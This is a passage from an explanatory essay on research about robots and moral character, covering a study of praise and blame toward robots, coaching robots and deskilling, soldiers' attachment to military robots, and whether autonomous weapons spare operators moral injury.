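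Practising on a robot is worthwhile, however, only if the habit carries over to people. Sparrow designed his own argument not to depend on this claim, which he thinks is caught in the same unresolved dispute as claims about the effects of violent video games and pornography. But he adds that researchers who build robots to educate people have to rely on it. A trainee pilot who practises in a flight simulator eventually has to fly a real aircraft, and an instructor can then see whether the skill has carried over. None of the experiments on cheating, attention and recycling included a comparable check.

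### Do observers praise kindness as much as they condemn cruelty?

Sparrow regretted that he had not tested how many people share his intuition. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) have since tested this in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*. They wrote 40 short descriptions of people's behaviour towards robots, covering ten levels from very bad to very good and four virtues (prudence, justice, courage and temperance). Each of 146 American adults read four descriptions from a single level. They rated the character of the person described on 24 items and then the moral permissibility of the behaviour on three, all on scales from 1 to 10.

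If Sparrow is right about people's intuitions, character ratings should fall far below neutral for bad behaviour but rise only slightly above it for good behaviour. Averaged across the virtues, however, the worst behaviour scored about 3.1 and the best about 7.9, each about 2.4 points from the midpoint of 5.5.

Wang and colleagues instead base their conclusion on the shape of the curve that relates character ratings to permissibility ratings. A cubic curve fitted best, explaining between 49% and 55% of the variation, and they count cubic curves as symmetrical. But this symmetry doesn't show that praise and blame are balanced. Every cubic *y* = *ax*³ + *bx*² + *cx* + *d* is symmetrical about the point where *x* = −*b*/(3*a*), which could fall anywhere on the scale. Praise and blame are balanced only if it falls where behaviour is morally neutral.

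They also classify quadratic curves as symmetrical, although a quadratic can have exactly the bend that Sparrow's view predicts. But quadratic curves explained at most half a percentage point more of the variation than straight lines did, which counts against a large asymmetry.

The three permissibility items were also a weak measure. Their Cronbach's alpha, which shows how consistently a set of items measures the same thing, was 0.288, and researchers usually look for 0.7 or more. A scale this noisy can hide a real bend in the curve. Participants made little distinction between the four virtues and seem to have judged each person simply as good or bad.

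The ratings are relevant to Sparrow's impression that his intuition is widely shared, at least among Americans reading about imaginary cases. They can't show whether the intuition is correct, since observers may praise things that don't deserve it. Sparrow grants that kindness to a robot is some evidence of a kind disposition, and the participants may have been responding only to that. The ratings also can't show whether being kind to a robot makes a person kinder, which is what matters for virtuous robotics.

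### Who chooses the virtues?

Even a robot that only prompts people to reflect on themselves draws attention to some things and not others, so somebody has to decide which. In *Virtuous integrative social robotics for ethical governance*, Arora, Marshall and colleagues (2025) propose public oversight of this decision. Unlike Cappuccio, they want to program virtue into the robots, which should behave as a virtuous human would. Panels of vetted people would choose the values for each use, such as sharing and honesty for young children or gratitude and discipline for teenagers. A panel would also have to approve each product before it went on sale, and everyone involved, including users, would need a government licence.

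This proposal brings back the difficulty that Cappuccio's approach was meant to avoid, because the robot would have to work out what a virtuous person would do. Arora and colleagues also describe social robots as artificial moral agents while saying that robots cannot bear moral responsibility. Still, they take seriously the question of whose goals a robot should serve, which applies equally to a robot that only gives reminders. For example, a man may want help with his temper, while the company that makes his robot would prefer to make him a loyal customer.

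Manipulation is a danger because the features that make a robot a good teacher also make it persuasive. In the recycling study, the children who found Pepper more credible and trustworthy also had more favourable attitudes to recycling. A robot that advertised sweets could presumably use the same trust. Coeckelbergh points out that companies will try to sell their robots as companions or friends, and so have an interest in how people understand those robots.

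One way to tell coaching from manipulation is to ask whether the method would still work if it were fully explained to the user. A reminder would, because the man with the temper can know why his robot is asking about his tone. Kaspar is a harder case because it says it is hurt when it can't be, and because adults have chosen the lesson for the child. Parents often use pretence to teach children, and this may be harmless if someone explains it later. Kaspar could instead say "that would hurt a person", which is true but might make less of an impression.

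The more serious objection is that people could come to depend on the robot, and it follows from Cappuccio's own theory of skill. Noticing that a child needs patience is part of being patient. The father who listens to his daughter when a robot prompts him is relying on someone else's knowledge, like the boxer with the hidden earpiece. He might even come to notice less by himself, in which case a robot meant to improve his character would have caused moral deskilling.

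A robot coach could avoid this by giving fewer prompts as the user improves and eventually none, like the training wheels in Dreyfus's account of learning. A company that charges a monthly fee has little reason to build such a robot. To find out whether the father had become more patient, researchers would have to take the robot away and see how he treated his daughter some months later.

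## What happens to soldiers' character when machines fight beside them or for them?

Soldiers drill their responses until they become automatic, often for situations in which a wrong response can kill somebody. If character consists largely of habits, military work should shape it strongly, for better or worse. At UNSW Canberra, Cappuccio has studied what happens when robots join a military team, and what could happen if weapons did the killing without a soldier. He did most of this work with Jai Galliott, a colleague in his research group.

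### Why soldiers grieve for robots

In Iraq and Afghanistan, soldiers gave their bomb-disposal robots names and genders, and mourned a damaged robot as they would a teammate. One team asked the repair workshop to mend their robot's parts rather than replace them, so that they would get the same robot back. At least one soldier risked his life to save a robot from enemy fire. In *Mapping Meaning and Purpose in Human-Robot Teams*, Cappuccio, Galliott and Sandoval (2021) try to explain why soldiers treated the robots this way even though the robots barely looked like animals, let alone people, and the soldiers knew they were machines.

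The explanation depends on the distinction between explicit and implicit anthropomorphism. Explicit anthropomorphism is what a person says or judges about a machine, while implicit anthropomorphism is pre-reflective and shows in how the person responds to it. Either can occur without the other. A soldier can wince when his robot loses a wheel while sincerely believing that it feels nothing, and an engineer can judge a program to be truly intelligent without feeling anything towards it.

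Psychologists disagree about how people understand each other, and Cappuccio and colleagues draw on both sides. According to cognitivist theories, people infer what others think, as when an observer sees a man reach for his coat and works out that he wants to leave. According to embodied theories, people respond directly to what others do, because they are familiar with their own bodies and with social situations. Cappuccio and colleagues suggest that inference explains the soldier's judgement about his robot and that embodied know-how explains his reaction to it. The reaction develops over months of working beside the robot under stress, and reading its technical manual does little to change it.

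They think nobody could remove this tendency. It appears early in childhood and is probably innate, and people see anger or fear even in simple shapes moving on a screen. They also consider it more than a lapse of reason, because soldiers use the same abilities to read their human teammates. It is more than a figure of speech too, since people react to the robot before they put their reaction into words.

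This explains the grief well, but not the soldier who risked enemy fire. He could grieve and still believe the robot was a machine, because grieving didn't require him to act against that belief. Under fire, he had to choose between acting on his attachment and acting on the belief. Unless he needed the robot to protect other people, he risked his life for something the army could replace. Attachment comes naturally to people, but that doesn't show he was right to act on it.

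### Reading a robot at speed

Cappuccio and colleagues also see a practical benefit in anthropomorphism, mainly in what they call "hot" scenarios. In a "cold" scenario, an analyst at a desk is in little danger and has time to study what a machine is doing. In a hot one, such as a firefight, a soldier has to act at once on what she sees, perhaps while her hands are busy. She needs hardly any attention to read a teammate's intentions from a glance or a change of pace. If a robot's explanations appeared only as text on a screen, she might have no attention to spare for them.

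Driving is their best example. An experienced driver can often tell from a car's movements that the person at the wheel is impatient, although he knows that the car itself has no desires. A self-driving vehicle that has learned from recordings of human drivers may be just as easy to read. Soldiers escorting a convoy alongside unmanned trucks could miss the cues they normally use to keep formation if the trucks moved in a neutral, mechanical way. Such cues also matter against an enemy. The designer of a fighter drone may want its movements to hide what it will do next from an opposing pilot, or to mislead him about it.

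They advise designers to build human-like cues, such as gestures, gaze direction and emotional expression, into military robots from the start, and to develop the robots and the soldiers' training together. Ideally a robot would adjust to its user, since some people like having a robot companion and others find the idea disturbing. *Saving Private Robot* (2022), by the same three authors, extends the argument to communication with allies, civilians and adversaries.

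Julie Carpenter, who has studied bomb-disposal teams, is more cautious about human-looking robots, especially two-legged ones. She fears that soldiers would become more attached to them and take risks to protect them. Cappuccio and colleagues reply that the evidence for this is scarce and anecdotal, and that monitoring and training could easily counter the danger. But they admit that evidence for the benefits is also sparse, and they rely partly on what car designers know about the "faces" of cars.

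Their confidence in training also conflicts with *Sympathy for Dolores*, in which Cappuccio argued that people cannot switch their moral habits on and off at will. If soldiers can easily learn not to care too much about a robot, other people could presumably learn to treat robots as machines without becoming callous.

Research at the University of South Australia gives Carpenter's worry some support. HR Career's *Robot emotion assessed* reports that the researchers found people must accept a robot as a teammate before it can be fully part of the team. But they also found a drawback to caring about it. Mark Billinghurst, one of the researchers, explained in Australia's Science Channel's *Troops are putting themselves in harms way to protect robot mates* that people may hesitate to put the robot at risk, which could be dangerous for soldiers. A commentary in War on the Rocks accordingly recommends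 that designers consider both the good and the bad psychological effects.

Designers could get some of the benefit without building a robot that looks human. For example, a truck can signal its next move by the way it slows down. This would not prevent attachment altogether, since soldiers grew attached to robots in Iraq and Afghanistan that hardly looked human.

### When a good robot is unwelcome

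A team can refuse to use a robot that it likes and relies on. Cappuccio and Galliott, with Friederike Eyssel and Alessandro Lanteri, imagine an airbase where a robot carries heavy parts across a long hangar. The ground crew find it friendly and useful, yet after a few weeks they have almost stopped using it, and some have tried to sabotage it. In interviews, crew members say they believe that keeping such robots permanently could give the teams at opposite ends of the hangar fewer chances to meet, and they worry that they would lose their jobs if more robots were brought in. Some managers also think it is wrong to give a machine a person's responsibility.

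In this example, the crew's willingness to treat the robot as a co-worker is *acceptance*, and their confidence in its work is *trust*. They lack *tolerance*, which depends on their beliefs about autonomous machines in general, so good experiences with one robot may do little to improve it. Cappuccio and his co-authors drafted questionnaires to measure tolerance, but had no experimental data on it yet.

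They describe tolerance as neutral, because fear of machines can be justified. They also suggest that intolerance of machines may have the same source as intolerance of other people, and compare it with racism. The comparison is harsh on the ground crew, whose worry about their jobs is specific and plausible. An army could usefully measure tolerance to predict whether its troops would use a robot, but it would still have to find out whether they were right to accept or reject it.

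Such beliefs may differ between countries. Cappuccio led a project on cultural attitudes to military autonomy in the Indo-Pacific, with Australian Defence funding. According to Security & Defence PLuS, this research has a practical use because allies need compatible attitudes to new technology if their forces are to work together. The project's conference programme (UNSW, 2023) also included the more sceptical question of whether culture plays any causal role in conflict at all. Cappuccio continued this work with *East Asian Attitudes Towards Defence Autonomous Technologies*, a 2026 article on what its subtitle calls the "cultural drivers".

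Most of this research is about whether people and machines work well together, and less of it is about whether working with robots makes soldiers better people. In *The Intimacies of Soldier-Robot Relations and the Making of Remote Warfare*, Hoijtink and Tröstl describe soldiers in the Arizona desert watching a test of a demining robot modelled on a stick insect. The robot lost one leg after another to the mines, until it was dragging itself along on the last. Hoijtink and Tröstl contrast the empathy people feel for military robots with the dehumanisation of local people that, in their view, remote warfare depends on.

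The contrast between how soldiers treat their robots and how they treat villagers suggests that compassion can be limited to the team. If compassion were a single habit that any practice strengthened, caring for robots should also make soldiers gentler with villagers. Life in a military unit encourages loyalty limited to the team, so a soldier's tenderness towards a robot is weak evidence of how he will treat a stranger.

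### Would autonomous weapons spare soldiers moral injury?

A bomb-disposal robot protects soldiers from physical harm. An autonomous weapon system, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention, might also spare them the experience of killing. Some existing weapons may already qualify, such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets and is the example given in RSIS's *Southeast Asia can't afford to sit out the killer robots debate*. Governments have discussed such weapons at the UN since 2013, and a group of governmental experts now leads the talks.

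Killing can cause moral injury, which is lasting harm from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's moral convictions. Suppose a soldier at a checkpoint fires on a car that doesn't stop, and then finds a family inside. He may have followed every rule and still be unable to forgive himself. In *A Taste of Armageddon* (2022), Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar ask whether armed forces are obliged to replace soldiers with machines to prevent such injuries. Bradley Strawser had similarly argued, in a 2010 article that PhilArchive lists among their references, that there is a duty to use drones to protect soldiers from physical danger.

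Cappuccio and colleagues ask whether autonomous weapons can reduce the risk of moral injury, and do so better than similar measures. They separately ask whether using the weapons for this purpose would be ethically desirable, even if it worked.

Both questions depend on what moral injury is. Cappuccio and colleagues treat it as a deterioration of character, and hold that just societies and institutions have a moral commitment to prevent it. Joseph Wiinikka-Lydon, whom they cite, similarly describes people who feel after a war that they can no longer strive to be good. Miller, in *Moral Injury, Moral Identity and Warfighting*, describes damage to a person's moral identity, which consists partly of what he cares about deeply. On accounts like these, a veteran might sleep well and keep a steady job but still have a moral injury, because he has stopped trying to be good.

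Cappuccio returned to the subject alone in *The invisible (yet real) wounds of character*, a 2025 article listed by UNSW Canberra. In the subtitle, he calls his method an "enactivist approach". Enactivism, a form of embodied cognition, explains the mind through what people do in their surroundings. An enactivist would look for the injury in how a veteran now sees and responds to other people, as well as in his memories and feelings.

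It is hard to treat moral injury simply as damage to character, because guilt can be a sign of good character. If the soldier at the checkpoint had felt nothing, his friends would have more reason to worry about him. An army cannot judge its soldiers' character by counting moral injuries, because soldiers without scruples would have none. Cappuccio and colleagues can allow for this because they compare moral injury with an opposite danger, moral deskilling.

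### What an operator would lose

A soldier, like the owner of an obedient robot, could lose moral skills through lack of practice if machines took over the tasks that develop those skills. Vallor developed this idea of moral deskilling by comparing it to what happened to machinists and artisans, whose practical skills lost their economic value when machines took over their work. She thinks new technology could weaken some moral skills and strengthen others. A soldier's moral skills might include holding fire under provocation, or telling a frightened man from a dangerous one. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, argues that the danger is real because soldiers normally acquire such virtues through repeated practice on the job.

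The example of a drone operator shows how concerns about moral injury and moral deskilling could conflict. Suppose that at first she fires the missiles herself. Her distance from the target doesn't necessarily protect her. *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury* argues that some operators may be highly engaged morally, and quotes a person who felt no fear but had "a soul-crushing experience". If operators do suffer moral injury, drones protect them less than the defenders of drones suppose. But the work also trains her. When she holds fire because a child has walked into the yard, she practises restraint, and next time she may check for children sooner.

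The air force then moves her to an autonomous system that chooses the targets, and she has thirty seconds to stop each attack. She no longer fires, but she can still suffer moral injury by failing to prevent a wrongful attack. Alexander argues in *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025) that people can become morally "enmeshed" with the machines in their team, which creates new forms of moral exposure. The operator might blame herself for a strike she barely had time to understand.

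She would also get less practice in judging for herself. Vallor has warned that deskilling remains a significant risk even when people supervise the weapons. People may also defer to the machine too easily. In experiments on simulated decisions to kill, participants changed their minds in most cases when an artificial adviser disagreed with them, even though it disagreed at random. Supervision could therefore leave the operator exposed to moral injury while weakening the judgement she needs to prevent it.

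Finally, the air force gives her no role in the attacks. She can no longer suffer moral injury from firing a missile or failing to stop one, although she may still feel ashamed of what her service does. She also gets no practice in restraint. That may not be a loss if nobody needs her to make these decisions any more, just as few people would call it a moral decline that soldiers no longer learn to fight with swords.

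Restraint is still useful, however, because someone must decide where to send the weapons, when to recall them and what to do if they fail. If officers have learned to make these decisions by doing jobs like hers, automating those jobs could leave later officers less prepared. Soldiers also need restraint when they guard prisoners or search a house.

Cappuccio and colleagues find that using autonomous weapons to prevent moral injury involves problematic trade-offs for cultivating military virtue. This is a reason for caution about one argument for these weapons, but it isn't a general case for banning them. A general verdict would also have to consider the people the weapons kill. It would be perverse to keep soldiers in the role so that they could practise restraint if machines killed fewer civilians, and sparing operators moral injury wouldn't justify using machines that killed more.

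The question about similar measures also matters, because an army might reduce moral injury and still keep the training the work provides. It could, for instance, allow more time for decisions or share responsibility for them among several people. Simulators might let operators practise holding fire without endangering anyone, though the army would have to check that the skill carried over to real missions.

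Both sides of the trade-off are hard to measure. Litz (2025), in *Moral injury*, calls the scientific study of the condition immature. The argument that machines deskill soldiers relies heavily on what happened in other trades.

The US Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded both this work on weapons and the research on teams. It has an obvious interest in troops who cooperate well with robots, but the argument it funded in *A Taste of Armageddon* counts against one reason for replacing troops with robots.

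*Virtues and Rules in War* (2025) defends military virtue against scholars who think that weapons like these make it less important. Their argument draws on a contentious but common view of war, that soldiers may kill each other because each side puts the other at risk. An army that attacks from safety loses this justification, and its soldiers seem to have little use for traditional virtues such as courage and mercy. They conclude that military ethics should rely on rules instead.

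Cappuccio's earlier work gives him a reason to defend it too, because rules don't determine their own application. An operator who knows the rule against attacking civilians still has to judge whether the men digging beside a road are burying a bomb or mending a pipe. A machine may learn to tell the difference, perhaps better than she can, but she has to be able to tell the difference herself to catch its mistakes.
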